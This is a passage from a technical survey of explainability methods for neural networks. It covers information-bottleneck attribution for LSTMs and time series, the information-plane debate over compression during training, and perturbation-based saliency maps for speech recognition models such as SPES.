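1. **Fit ordinary IBA at a hidden layer.** This gives a noisy hidden layer $Z^*$ that still produces the right label.
2. **Find an input mask that has the same effect.** Add noise to the embeddings, run the network up to the hidden layer, and adjust the mask and the noise until the result has the same distribution as $Z^*$. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of hidden layer apart, and the mask improves by making them harder to distinguish. For the LSTM, the discriminator is a small recurrent network.
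3. **Fit a second input mask.** Minimise the classification loss plus an information penalty, as in IBA, but use the mask from the adversarial step as a prior, a first guess about which parts of the input matter.

The LSTM's weights stay fixed, so InputIBA explains the original model. It needs access to the network's gradients and still assumes that noise is independent across features.

### How the prior changes the cost

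Let $g$ be the prior mask value for one embedding feature, $m$ the final mask value, and $r$ the feature's distance from its mean in standard deviations. InputIBA compares the feature as seen through mask $m$ with the same feature as seen through the more restrictive mask $gm$. The cost is the KL divergence between the two:

$$\text{cost in bits} = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\ln\frac{1-gm}{1-m} + \frac{(1-m)^2 + m^2(1-g)^2r^2}{2(1-gm)^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

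With $g=0$, the comparison is with pure noise, and the formula reduces to IBA's. With $g=1$, the two distributions are identical, so the logarithm is zero, the middle term is one half, and the cost is zero. For $r=2$ and $m=0.5$, the cost falls as follows:

| Prior mask value | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 |

The prior therefore reduces the penalty on features that the hidden layer seemed to need, but it also removes one of IBA's main advantages. IBA compares every input with the same Gaussian, so on average its penalty can't be lower than the amount of information that passes through. InputIBA's reference contains the input itself, so a feature can pass almost unchanged without any penalty. For this reason, the map shows mask values from 0 to 1 rather than bits.

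Mistakes in the prior also have unequal effects. If the prior wrongly excludes a word, the classification loss can still raise that word's mask value, with the same penalty as in IBA. But when the prior wrongly includes a word that has no effect on the output, neither the loss nor the penalty pushes the mask value down, so it can stay at its initial value. A low final value is therefore more informative than a high one, and a value of zero means the same as it does in IBA.

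### The evidence on film reviews

InputIBA, LIME and integrated gradients all highlighted relevant words in the example review, which begins "this is easily and clearly the best". Zhang and colleagues also ran two larger tests on IMDB. The first, Sensitivity-N, masks a random share of the words and measures how well the sum of their attributions correlates with the change in output. InputIBA had the highest correlation when the test masked less than half of the text, with LIME close behind.

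The second was a deletion test that replaced words, ten at a time, with a token for unknown words, followed by the reverse test, which restored them. InputIBA again did well, and so did integrated gradients, even though it was among the worst methods on the image versions of both tests. Zhang and colleagues report the text results as curves without numerical scores, so the size of InputIBA's lead is hard to judge.

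This is weak evidence for recurrent networks in general. It covers one LSTM, one dataset and one kind of task, and the comparison leaves out LRP and occlusion, which did well in earlier tests on LSTMs. The comparison also leaves out IBA on the embeddings, so it doesn't show whether the adversarial step is worth adding. The image experiments were broader and included tests that retrained the classifier or randomised its weights.

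InputIBA is also slow. It took 24 seconds per photograph on a high-end graphics card, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra optimisation takes time and that the whole procedure is complicated. They give no time for the LSTM, but at the same speed, 25,000 reviews would take about a week.

### Selecting words for a second network

VIBI, short for variational information bottleneck for interpretation, avoids hidden layers altogether. It comes from *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (2019), which Bang, Xie and colleagues published at a conference in 2021. VIBI trains two new networks. The explainer reads the input and gives each word, phrase or sentence a probability of being selected. The approximator sees only the selected parts and tries to reproduce the original model's output. If $x$ is the input, $t$ the selection and $y$ the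 original model's output, training maximises

$$I(t; y) - \beta\, I(x; t)$$

so the selection should say much about the output and little else about the input. The user fixes the number of parts to select, which means that a review with one decisive word gets as many highlights as a review with ten.

VIBI needs only the original model's outputs, so it can explain a model of any architecture, including an LSTM, without changing it. But VIBI selects words that let the approximator predict those outputs, and the original model may have used other words. For example, the explainer could select "the" in every positive review and "a" in every negative one. The approximator would learn this code and match the original model's outputs perfectly, even though neither word had influenced them. *TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem signalling.

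An outside test raises some concern about VIBI. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tuned VIBI on IMDB and found a faithfulness score of about 56% in each of four settings. If that score measures how often the selected words lead to the original prediction, it is only slightly better than guessing between two classes. An LSTM was the most accurate approximator on that dataset, but this does not show how well VIBI explains an LSTM.

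*Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining (XCR)* (2022) raises a related objection. When VIBI was trained on the true labels instead of the original model's outputs, it selected features that were similar or better. A method that selects the same words either way may be explaining the task rather than the model. However, an accurate model's outputs mostly match the true labels, so the two versions should usually agree. Texts that the model gets wrong would be a better test, because the two versions have different targets there.

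### Compressing the model's own attention

Another approach is to build the bottleneck into the classifier. *Attending via both Fine-tuning and Compressing* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this with variational information bottleneck attention (VAT), on an LSTM and on BERT. The classifier averages the hidden vectors using attention weights. Two small networks use this average to compute the mean and spread of a distribution, and the classifier predicts the label from a random sample of it. The loss penalises how far this distribution departs from a fixed Gaussian, so the sample should contain little beyond what predicts the label.

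Training alternates between improving the encoder's vectors (the encoder is the LSTM or BERT) with the attention fixed, and training the attention under the information penalty with the encoder fixed. As with input-cell attention, this produces a new model, so its map can't explain an LSTM that is already in use. Across eight text classification datasets, average accuracy rose from 82.33% to 83.19% for the attention LSTM and from 86.52% to 87.27% for BERT with attention.

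Zhou and colleagues then deleted the five words with the highest attention weights and measured the drop in accuracy on three datasets. The results are below, in percentage points. TREC sorts questions by type, and Subj separates subjective sentences from objective ones.

| Encoder and dataset | Random words | Ordinary attention | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.30 | 5.27 | 6.13 |
| LSTM, TREC | 19.40 | 31.00 | 37.20 |
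| LSTM, Subj | 1.50 | 2.10 | 6.30 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.60 | 2.81 | 3.17 |
| BERT, TREC | 65.80 | 71.60 | 72.20 |
| BERT, Subj | 45.70 | 45.70 | 45.80 |

VAT improves clearly on ordinary attention with the LSTM but hardly at all with BERT. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy using separately trained models that lack this attention layer, so the test shows that VAT finds words useful for the task, but not that the VAT model relied on them.

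The attention weights also apply to hidden vectors, so the problem with IBA arises here too. Zhou and colleagues cite "A very funny movie", where ordinary attention favoured "movie", as an example of attention to an irrelevant word. But by the time an LSTM reaches "movie", it has already read "very funny", and the hidden vector there may contain both words, so high attention at that position could be quite accurate. VAT may move the weight to "funny", but its loss doesn't require the hidden vector at each position to represent the word at that position.

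### Masks for time series

TimeX++, the method of Liu and colleagues, is for numerical series such as heart recordings, in which each value has a fixed position and can change slightly. It keeps the original classifier and trains an explainer around it:

1. An extractor network gives every value in the series a probability $\pi$ of being kept and samples a mask of zeros and ones.
2. Gaussian noise replaces the values that the mask removes.
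3. Another network, the conditioner, generates a complete series. The loss keeps it close to the noisy version and to the distribution of real data.
4. The original classifier reads both the real series and the generated one, and the loss penalises any difference between its predictions.

TimeX++ includes the conditioner because a masked series, like the altered inputs in a deletion test, may resemble nothing in the training data. An earlier method, TimeX, fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on masked series to address this. But the copy can learn to use signals encoded in the mask, as VIBI's approximator can, and the map then partly explains the copy instead of the original classifier. TimeX++ sends the generated series to the original classifier, which can't learn to use those signals.

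The conditioner could bring the problem back in another form. It receives the mask and the whole original series, including the values that the mask removed, so it could restore evidence that the map marks as unimportant. The main restraint is the term that keeps the generated series close to the noisy version. When Liu and colleagues removed that term, the score for finding the relevant part of heart recordings fell from 0.660 to 0.152 (1 is perfect).

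The information penalty also works differently from IBA's. For each value in the series, it is

$$\pi \ln\frac{\pi}{\rho} + (1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-\pi}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues use 0.5 and describe the penalty as a way to get small, nearly deterministic masks. Yet at that setting the cost is zero when $\pi = 0.5$, and it rises to 0.69 nats at both 0 and 1. By itself, the penalty pushes a value that doesn't matter towards a coin toss and not towards removal. Scores near 0.5 may therefore mean "not needed", and only their ranking is easy to interpret. The cost also ignores the value itself, so it doesn't measure how much information the series contains.

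The 2026 successor, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, reports results for an LSTM. The table shows how well each map identified the values known to determine the label, and 1 is again a perfect score. FreqShapes and SeqComb-MV are synthetic datasets. In the heart recordings, the values known to determine the label are those in the sharp spike of each beat.

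| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.928 | 0.237 | 0.504 |
| WinIT, a masking method | 0.417 | 0.352 | 0.363 |
| TimeX | 0.990 | 0.130 | 0.606 |
| TimeX++ | 0.994 | 0.405 | 0.651 |

TimeX++ has the best score in all three columns, but on SeqComb-MV its score fell from 0.759 with a transformer classifier to 0.405 with the LSTM, where TimeX failed to converge. These scores compare the map with the data, not with what the LSTM used, so the drop could come from the explainer or from the LSTM relying on other values.

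The successor also trains a version that changes only the highlighted values to try to switch the prediction to a chosen label, which gives more direct evidence about the original LSTM. On the heart recordings, this version succeeded in 77% of cases with a mask covering about 14% of the values. A competing method, AB-CF, always succeeded but changed 57% of the values.

Training the explainer takes 3 to 15 minutes per data split, after which it needs one forward pass per series. On one industrial dataset, computing the maps took 0.9 seconds with TimeX++ and 124 seconds with integrated gradients. The loss has several weights that may need tuning for each dataset. TimeX++ is hard to transfer to text because a generated series of embeddings may not correspond to any words.

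### Choosing a method for a fixed model

VAT can be used only if the model can be retrained. For an LSTM that reads text, occlusion and LRP with the signal rule are better starting points than any bottleneck, because they take less compute and have been compared on more recurrent tasks. InputIBA is useful for the narrower question of which words are enough to keep the prediction. The user can check the result by replacing all but the high-scoring words with the unknown-word token and running the original LSTM on this input. If the predicted label changes, the high-scoring words were not enough.

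Occlusion and LIME work even when only the model's outputs are available. VIBI makes sense mainly when there are enough texts to justify training two extra networks, and its selections also need to be checked on the original model. TimeX++ is the better choice for large numbers of numerical series. Training its explainer requires passing gradients through the classifier, so access to the outputs alone isn't enough, even though Liu and colleagues call the classifier a black box.

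## Measuring information by layer and time step

The bottleneck methods above score the parts of one input. Researchers also use the information bottleneck to describe a whole model. They run the model over a dataset and estimate how much information each layer contains about the inputs and the labels. This produces a curve for each layer rather than a saliency map. The curve's shape often depends more on the estimation method than on the model.

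### The information plane

The information plane plots the mutual information between a layer's activations $T$ and the input $X$, $I(X;T)$, on the horizontal axis, and the mutual information between $T$ and the label $Y$, $I(T;Y)$, on the vertical axis. Each layer has one point at each stage of training.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) plotted these points for small fully connected networks with tanh units. Each input had 12 binary values, giving 4,096 possible inputs, and the label was binary. The layers had between 2 and 12 units. They estimated the information by dividing each unit's range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and counting how often each combination of bins occurred.

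In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's plots, the layers gained information about the label during a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches of examples. They believed this compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

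### 15.6 bits, whatever the layer

Suppose a network reads 50,000 distinct film reviews, all equally likely, and one of its layers gives every review a different vector. The vector then identifies the review, so

$$I(X;T) = \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}$$

Every layer that keeps the reviews distinct has 15.6 bits of information about the input. If half the reviews are positive, each of these layers also has exactly 1 bit about the label. Both values are the same in a trained network and in one with random weights, so all these layers fall on the same point in the information plane.

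Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) make this argument in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* for any network with no internal noise and a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh. The information a layer carries about the input is constant for almost all weights when the set of inputs is finite, and infinite when the inputs are continuous. When the researchers repeated the original measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves converged to 12 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 4,096, the number of possible inputs.

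To get an information curve that changes during training, the researcher has to discard detail, either by binning the activations or by adding noise to them. A single neuron can show the effect if it has four equally likely inputs (−3, −1, 1 and 3) and a weight that grows during training. The table compares the exact information with the binned estimate, which uses 30 bins from −1 to 1 for tanh and 100 bins from 0 to 15 for ReLU.

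| Weight | Tanh, binned | Tanh, exact | ReLU, binned | ReLU, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 0.5 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 5 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |

With tanh, the estimate rises and then falls, as in the two phases, although the four outputs stay distinct throughout. At a weight of 5, the outputs for 1 and 3 are both so close to 1 that they share a bin. With ReLU, the estimate rises and stays there, but this rise is also an artefact, because at a weight of 0.01 all the outputs fall into the lowest bin. (The exact value for ReLU is lower because it sets both negative inputs to zero.)

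Added noise causes a similar problem. If a Gaussian activation and the noise both have a variance of 1, the noisy activation contains 0.5 bits about the original. Multiplying the activation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but raises the estimate to 3.3 bits.

### The rebuttal and the replies

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the original result with tanh. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. They explained the difference with a one-neuron model like the one above, where a tanh unit saturates as the weights grow but a ReLU unit doesn't.

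Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the updates causes compression and whether compression helps networks generalise. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the whole training set, which removes that randomness. With only 30% of the data, tanh networks compressed but still overfitted. Linear networks could generalise well without compressing. These results contradict the claim that compression explains generalisation, though the researchers had to assume some noise to get a finite value for information in the linear networks too.

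One of their experiments supports part of the original idea. They gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, but this fall was not visible in the total information about the input, which showed no compression. The network learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs while it fitted the useful ones, not in a later phase.

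During the public review of Saxe and colleagues' paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did compress, according to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression phase in ReLU networks.

Later studies did not settle whether networks compress information. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fits the bins to the distribution of activations and finds that fixed bins underestimate compression in a ReLU network. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) uses another estimator and also finds both phases. Lorenzen and colleagues list 21 studies from the review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*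 (2020). Six found compression, six didn't, and nine had mixed results.

### What survives a change of estimator

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to estimate the information by training networks whose activations can take only a few values. When two inputs give the same rounded activations, the later layers receive identical values for both. The information is therefore finite and can be calculated exactly. They used the original 12-bit task with both activation functions.

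Fitting occurred in every layer, and the output layer compressed in every experiment. Only the last hidden layer compressed with tanh, and no hidden layer did with ReLU. In larger networks, the hidden layers kept all the inputs distinct even at low precision, so they didn't compress. The original finding therefore doesn't hold for networks in general, although it wasn't just an artefact of binning.

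Goldfeld and colleagues instead built noise into the network during both training and use. A small amount barely affected a classifier of handwritten digits, which made about 50 errors without noise and 51 at a noise level of 0.1, but at 0.5 it made about 2,200. In these networks, the information fell when the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together, because the noise then made them harder to distinguish. Other measures found the same clustering in networks without noise. It is therefore safer to describe the early plots as showing clustering than a loss of information.

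These methods are hard to scale up because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. For one small network, the theoretical guarantee of Goldfeld and colleagues required 4 billion samples for a fairly loose error bound, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference. Binning doesn't help with wide layers either. Even with two bins per unit, a layer of 512 units has $2^{512}$ possible combinations. Nearly every review can have its own combination, so the estimate stays at 15.6 bits.

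### A state for every time step

A recurrent network has a hidden state at every time step, so each layer produces a series of points in the information plane. These points can move over time for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. After one word, the state can distinguish reviews only by their first word. After a dozen words, almost every review is unique, so the information rises to near its maximum of 15.6 bits. If only 10,000 reviews are long enough to reach step 300, the maximum there is 13.3 bits, and the drop can look like forgetting.

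In a plain feedforward network, a later layer can't contain more information about the input than an earlier one. This isn't true of a stacked LSTM, because the second layer also receives its own previous state. At a given step, it may therefore contain information that the first layer has already lost.

For a network that predicts a sequence, there may be no label except the rest of the sequence. *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013) therefore plots information about the future against information about the past, for neurons in the eye. Dong, Oktay and colleagues (2019), in *On Predictive Information in RNNs*, made the same plot for recurrent networks. If $Z$ is the hidden state with noise added, the two quantities are

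$$I_{\text{past}} = I(Z; X_{\text{past}}), \qquad I_{\text{future}} = I(Z; X_{\text{future}})$$

A state is efficient if it holds the most information about the future that is possible for the amount it holds about the past. Dong and colleagues used the motion of a noisy spring, for which they could calculate this maximum exactly. They trained a simple recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, each with 32 units, to predict the next position.

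When they added noise only after training, all three fell well short of the limit, but networks trained with the noise came close to it. The LSTM was less efficient than the simpler network, perhaps because it was harder to train. Dong and colleagues conclude that ordinary recurrent networks store more about the past than prediction requires. But a network trained without noise is not optimized to protect useful information from noise, so the gap may partly reflect how fragile the state is rather than how much irrelevant history it contains.

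Their estimates are more careful than most. They computed lower and upper bounds for the past and trained a second network to estimate a lower bound for the future. This network soon memorised its training examples and overestimated the information, so they measured the information on separate data. On the spring, the estimates matched the known values for the best possible representation. However, the lower bound for the past can't exceed the logarithm of the number of sequences compared at once, which is 12 bits for their batches of 4,096.

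Training with noise also helped on drawings of sheep recorded as pen strokes, although the best possible result for these drawings is unknown. With only 100 training drawings, information about the future levelled off once the networks held about 5.8 bits of information about the past. Networks near that point also produced the best-looking drawings.

Predictive information can appear in a network that was never trained to predict. In *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* (2026), recurrent networks learned to remove noise from a sequence of tokens. At intermediate noise levels, their states developed information about the next token beyond what the current token provides. The experiment tested this by comparing prediction errors with those of a simple model given only the current token. This comparison is easier to apply to an LSTM because it doesn't require estimating mutual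 information in bits.

*Information Bottleneck for Multi-Task LSTMs* (Baker, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper, applies the information-plane idea to LSTMs that learn several tasks. It measures the information that layers share with the labels, the input features and each other, using simulated data and sentiment analysis. If a layer contains much more information about one label than another under the same noise or binning, the difference is easier to interpret than either value alone. But the results describe the LSTM's behaviour over a dataset, so they can't replace a saliency map for a particular review.

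### FlowNIB and the direction of reading

Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, compare models that read text in both directions, such as RoBERTa, with models that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2. Their method, FlowNIB, builds on an estimator called MINE. MINE trains a small network, the critic, to give high scores to real pairs of input and representation and low scores to mismatched pairs. If $C$ is the critic's score, the estimate is

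$$I(X;Z) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[C] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{C}\big]$$

FlowNIB scales this estimate by the representation's effective dimension, which measures how evenly its variance is spread over different directions. Two equally strong directions give an effective dimension of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. Training then maximises

$$\alpha\,\hat I(X;Z) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat I(Z;Y)$$

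where $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 according to a schedule that the user sets.

The resulting plots show fitting followed by compression, but the schedule could produce this pattern by itself, because training rewards only information about the input at the start and only information about the label by the end. Kowsher and colleagues found that a slower schedule delays the compression. They also fine-tuned each language model first, then extracted its hidden layers and trained a small network with FlowNIB on each one. The plots therefore show how those small networks changed during training, not how the language model did.

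Across 16 datasets, bidirectional models had higher information estimates for both the input and the label than models that read from left to right. RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, had higher estimates than the left-to-right MobileLLM-600M. The bidirectional models were also more accurate. DeBERTa-v3-Large averaged 84.7% on the classification tasks, compared with 76.6% for MobileLLM-600M.

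The higher estimates don't show that direction is the cause, because these models also differ in their design and training data. Kowsher and colleagues offer a proof that reading in both directions preserves at least as much information, but it compares a left-to-right representation with the same representation plus a right-to-left one. Adding a vector can't reduce the information, but RoBERTa isn't GPT-2 with an extra vector, so the proof doesn't cover this comparison. If both models keep all 50,000 reviews distinct, both sets of representations contain 15.6 bits about the input. A difference in the estimates would then reflect the scaling or how easily the critic can extract information from the representations, rather than a difference in mutual information. It may still matter for a classifier.

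### Following a model through pretraining

Because Kowsher and colleagues started from models that had finished pretraining, their results can't show whether language models compress during it. Pretraining does provide a direct measure of the fitting half. If $H$ is the entropy of the next token and the loss is in the same units, then

$$I(Z;\text{next token}) \ge H - \text{loss}$$

As the loss falls, the lower bound on the information about the next token rises. $H$ is unknown for real text, but it is the same at every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), so changes in the bound between checkpoints are still meaningful.

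Compression is harder to measure. If a model maps a million different passages to different activations at every checkpoint, those activations always carry 19.9 bits about which passage it read. Any fall in the measured information must then come from the added noise, the binning or the critic used for the estimate. A comparison between checkpoints should at least use the same passages and scale the noise to the size of the activations, since activations can grow during training.

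The loss also mixes two kinds of error, which Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, separates:

$$\text{excess loss} = \text{information missing from } Z + \text{error of the prediction head}$$

The prediction head turns the representation $Z$ into probabilities. If a checkpoint's loss is 0.5 bits above the best possible value, the representation might lack 0.1 bits of useful information while the head does not use another 0.4 bits that are there. A researcher can test for this by freezing the representation and training a stronger head on it. If the loss on new text falls by 0.3 bits, the representation already contained at least 0.3 bits of useful information that the original head did not use.

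## Saliency maps for speech models

A saliency map over a spectrogram can show which part of a recording led a speech recogniser to output a particular word. Because a spectrogram is a grid of continuous values, early researchers reused image methods with few changes, but the maps were often hard to read. Later methods mask groups of cells that belong to the same sound and measure the effect on one output token at a time.

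### How a spectrogram differs from a photograph

Unlike a photograph, where an object keeps its identity when it moves in any direction, a spectrogram has time on one axis and frequency on the other. Moving a pattern sideways only changes when the sound occurs, but moving it up changes the sound itself. Vowels differ mainly in their formants, the frequencies that the vocal tract amplifies, and a shift of a few hundred hertz can turn one vowel into another. A vowel also has energy in several separate frequency bands at once, so the evidence for it rarely forms one compact region.

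Neighbouring frames (columns) of a spectrogram are largely redundant. Because the windows overlap, each frame usually shares about 60% of its sound with the next, and a 100-millisecond vowel fills about ten similar frames. Blanking out one of these frames may not change the model's output even if the vowel determines the word, just as masking one of two synonyms may not change a sentiment score.

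Each token in a transcript needs its own saliency map. If ten seconds of speech has 80,000 cells, a 30-token transcript needs 2.4 million scores, not counting the influence of earlier tokens on later ones. Usually neither the training data nor the output lists when each token occurs, so a researcher needs a separate program to align the words with the sound before checking whether a map highlights the right moment.

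### Early transfers from image methods

Krug and Stober (2018) applied LRP and sensitivity analysis to a fully convolutional recogniser that turned spectrograms into characters. Alishahi and colleagues report that the maps for single recordings rarely showed interpretable patterns, even though the network was about as close to an image classifier as a recogniser can be. Averaging all frames the network assigned to the same letter made the patterns somewhat clearer, but an average describes how a letter usually sounds, not why the network chose it in one recording. Krug and Stober judged the maps by eye, so their result doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or only hard to read.

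Trinh and Mandel made importance maps with noise instead of derivatives. Their method, as described in *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024), covers the spectrogram with white noise except inside randomly placed ellipses, or "bubbles", where the speech comes through. After many runs, it correlates the noise in each spectrogram cell with whether the recogniser's output for a word changed. Cells where noise tends to change the word get high scores.

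Trinh and Mandel (2020), in *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, tested such maps by adding noise to the cells marked as most important for one word. If the map is right, that word should change and the others should not. This assumes that the recogniser predicts each word independently. Most current recognisers output one token at a time, using their earlier output as input, so an error in the third word can change the fourth even if the fourth word's audio is intact.

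A related method, from Kavaki and Mandel (2020), trains a second network to add as much noise as possible while keeping the transcript accurate. It resembles IBA, but it adds noise to the spectrogram itself, so the map needs no enlarging and hidden layers can't mix up its positions. According to Fucci and colleagues, the highlighted regions only loosely matched meaningful features of speech.

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, adapted LIME to phoneme recognition, which outputs a sequence of speech sounds. Their variants perturb segments of time and fit a simple local model to the results. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, report that a version with a time constraint was more reliable on TIMIT, a set of read sentences, but needed manual segmentation and many perturbations. TIMIT lists the start and end of every phoneme,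 so a researcher can check whether a map highlights the time when the phoneme was spoken. But a recogniser may identify a consonant partly from the vowel next to it, so a map that highlights the vowel isn't necessarily wrong.

### SPES, step by step

SPES, short for Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-text Generation, is the method of Fucci and colleagues. It treats the recogniser as a black box and makes two maps for each output token, one over the spectrogram and one over the earlier output:

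1. **Group the cells.** A clustering algorithm joins neighbouring cells with similar energy, so that a patch tends to follow the outline of a formant or a burst of noise. It does this at three scales, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second. At the middle scale, a patch covers about 16 cells.
2. **Mask at random.** Set each patch to zero with probability 0.5, and repeat this 20,000 times. The software has normalised the spectrogram, so zero represents average energy.
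3. **Measure the effect.** Run the model on each masked spectrogram with the same earlier tokens, and compute the KL divergence between the original and the new probabilities over the whole vocabulary.
4. **Average.** The score of a cell is the average divergence over the runs that masked it.
5. **Repeat for the text.** Set the embeddings of random earlier tokens to zero, with probability 0.4, in 2,000 further runs on the full recording.
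6. **Rescale.** Standardise each map, then put both on a common scale from 0 to 1.

If $r_n$ is the divergence in run $n$ and $M_n$ is 0 in the masked cells and 1 elsewhere, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_n r_n\,(1 - M_n)}{\sum_n (1 - M_n)}$$

Half of the other patches are also missing in every run, so an irrelevant cell gets the average divergence of all runs instead of zero, and only the differences between cells are meaningful.

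The KL divergence picks up changes that the token's own probability misses. Suppose the model gives "plain" a probability of 0.5, "plane" 0.4 and all other tokens together 0.1, and a mask changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The probability of "plain" hasn't changed, but the divergence is 0.42 nats. But the score has no sign, so it doesn't separate evidence for "plain" from evidence against it, and part of it concerns "plane".

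Fucci and colleagues tested SPES on MuST-C, a set of recorded talks, with one model that transcribes English and two that translate it into German and Spanish. The models have 113 million parameters and combine a Conformer encoder, a transformer with added convolutions, with a transformer decoder. For the deletion test, they averaged the maps of all tokens in a sentence and blanked the highest-scoring cells in steps of 5%. If the map is good, this should quickly make the output worse. They scored transcription by the area under the curve of the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words per hundred, where higher is better. For translation they used the same area for BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, where lower is better. Map size is smaller when fewer cells have high scores.

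| Method | Transcription, error area | German translation, BLEU area | Map size (transcription) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking single cells | 71.39 | 8.79 | 47.85 |
| Bubbles | 65.02 | 10.85 | 36.92 |
| SPES | 92.54 | 2.34 | 29.71 |
| SPES with a fixed grid | 90.73 | 2.84 | 33.31 |
| SPES with token probability | 87.44 | 4.76 | 29.85 |

Replacing the KL divergence with the drop in the token's probability worsens the results most. Replacing the energy-based patches with a grid worsens them much less, although it makes the maps 12 to 13% larger. The bubble method had only 1,000 runs because it is slower, but SPES also did better when both methods had 1,000 runs.

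The comparison is still narrow. It includes no gradient or LRP method. SPES and the test both replace cells with zeros, and Fucci and colleagues chose the settings with the same kind of deletion test, on other recordings. Because the test combines the maps of a whole sentence, it provides little evidence of whether the map for one token is right.

The map over the earlier text has even less support. When Fucci and colleagues varied the masking probability for earlier tokens from 0.1 to 0.9, the deletion score stayed between 94.42 and 94.50. The deletion test removes only sound, so it doesn't measure the quality of the text map. Their evidence for the text map is that it looks plausible, for instance because it links a closing bracket to the opening one, and the German "zu" to an earlier "um" that starts the same construction.

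### Phonetic cues in the maps

In SPES's first tests, the maps for "so" had high scores above 4,000 Hz, where an "s" has most of its energy, and the maps for "no" peaked near 300 Hz, where an "n" has most of its energy. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Phonetics*, extended this analysis to vowels, fricatives (hissing sounds such as "s" and "f") and plosives (sounds such as "t" that block the air and release it). They used TIMIT sentences, each read by seven people, and kept the 2,191 of 3,150 recordings that a Conformer-based recogniser transcribed without error.

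They marked the top 3% of cells in each map and measured how often a known acoustic cue fell inside them. The cue is a formant frequency for vowels and the frequency with the most energy for the other sounds, measured at the moment of release for plosives.

| Cue | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First formant, all vowels | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Second formant | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| Third formant | 46.5% | 47.2% |
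| Fourth formant | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| Peak of "sh" | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| Peak of "f" | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| Burst of "t" | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Burst of "p" | 22.1% | 22.0% |

People also tell vowels apart mainly by their first two formants, so the results fit what phoneticians would expect. The highlights covered nearly the full length of most vowels. For plosives, they covered the release more than the often silent closure before it.

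Part of this pattern could come from the masking. SPES sets masked cells to zero, which leaves a cell of average energy unchanged but greatly changes a formant or a burst, whose energy is far above average. The sound "f" spreads its energy thinly, so masking any one patch of it removes little. The maps may therefore highlight loud cells whatever the recogniser does, much as a black baseline hides dark objects in a photograph. Repeating the analysis with another replacement value would show how much of the pattern remains. The study also leaves out every sentence with a mistake, so it can't show which cues are missing when recognition fails.

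### One word instead of another

"I am curious" becomes "sono curiosa" in Italian if the speaker is a woman and "sono curioso" if the speaker is a man. A SPES map for "curiosa" mostly shows where the speaker said "curious", not why the model chose the feminine form. Explaining that choice requires a contrastive map, which, as with text, needs a foil, in this case "curioso". In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) built such maps on SPES and found that two standard choices from work on text didn't work for speech.

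When a word is made of several tokens, multiplying their probabilities overestimates the word's probability if it is also the start of a longer word, as "professore" is of "professoressa". Conti and colleagues therefore also include the probability that the next token starts a new word or is punctuation.

The second is the score. Work on text often takes the drop in the target's probability under a mask and subtracts the drop in the foil's. Conti and colleagues instead compute the target's share $s$ of the two probabilities and measure how far the mask lowers it:

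$$\text{score} = s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{masked}}, \qquad s = \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{target}} + p_{\text{foil}}}$$

Suppose the model assigns "curiosa" a probability of 0.60 and "curioso" 0.01 when it hears the full recording. Mask A halves both probabilities, perhaps by hiding the word itself. Mask B hides something about the voice.

| | "curiosa" | "curioso" | Difference score | Relative score |
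|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask A | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.295 | 0 |
| Mask B | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

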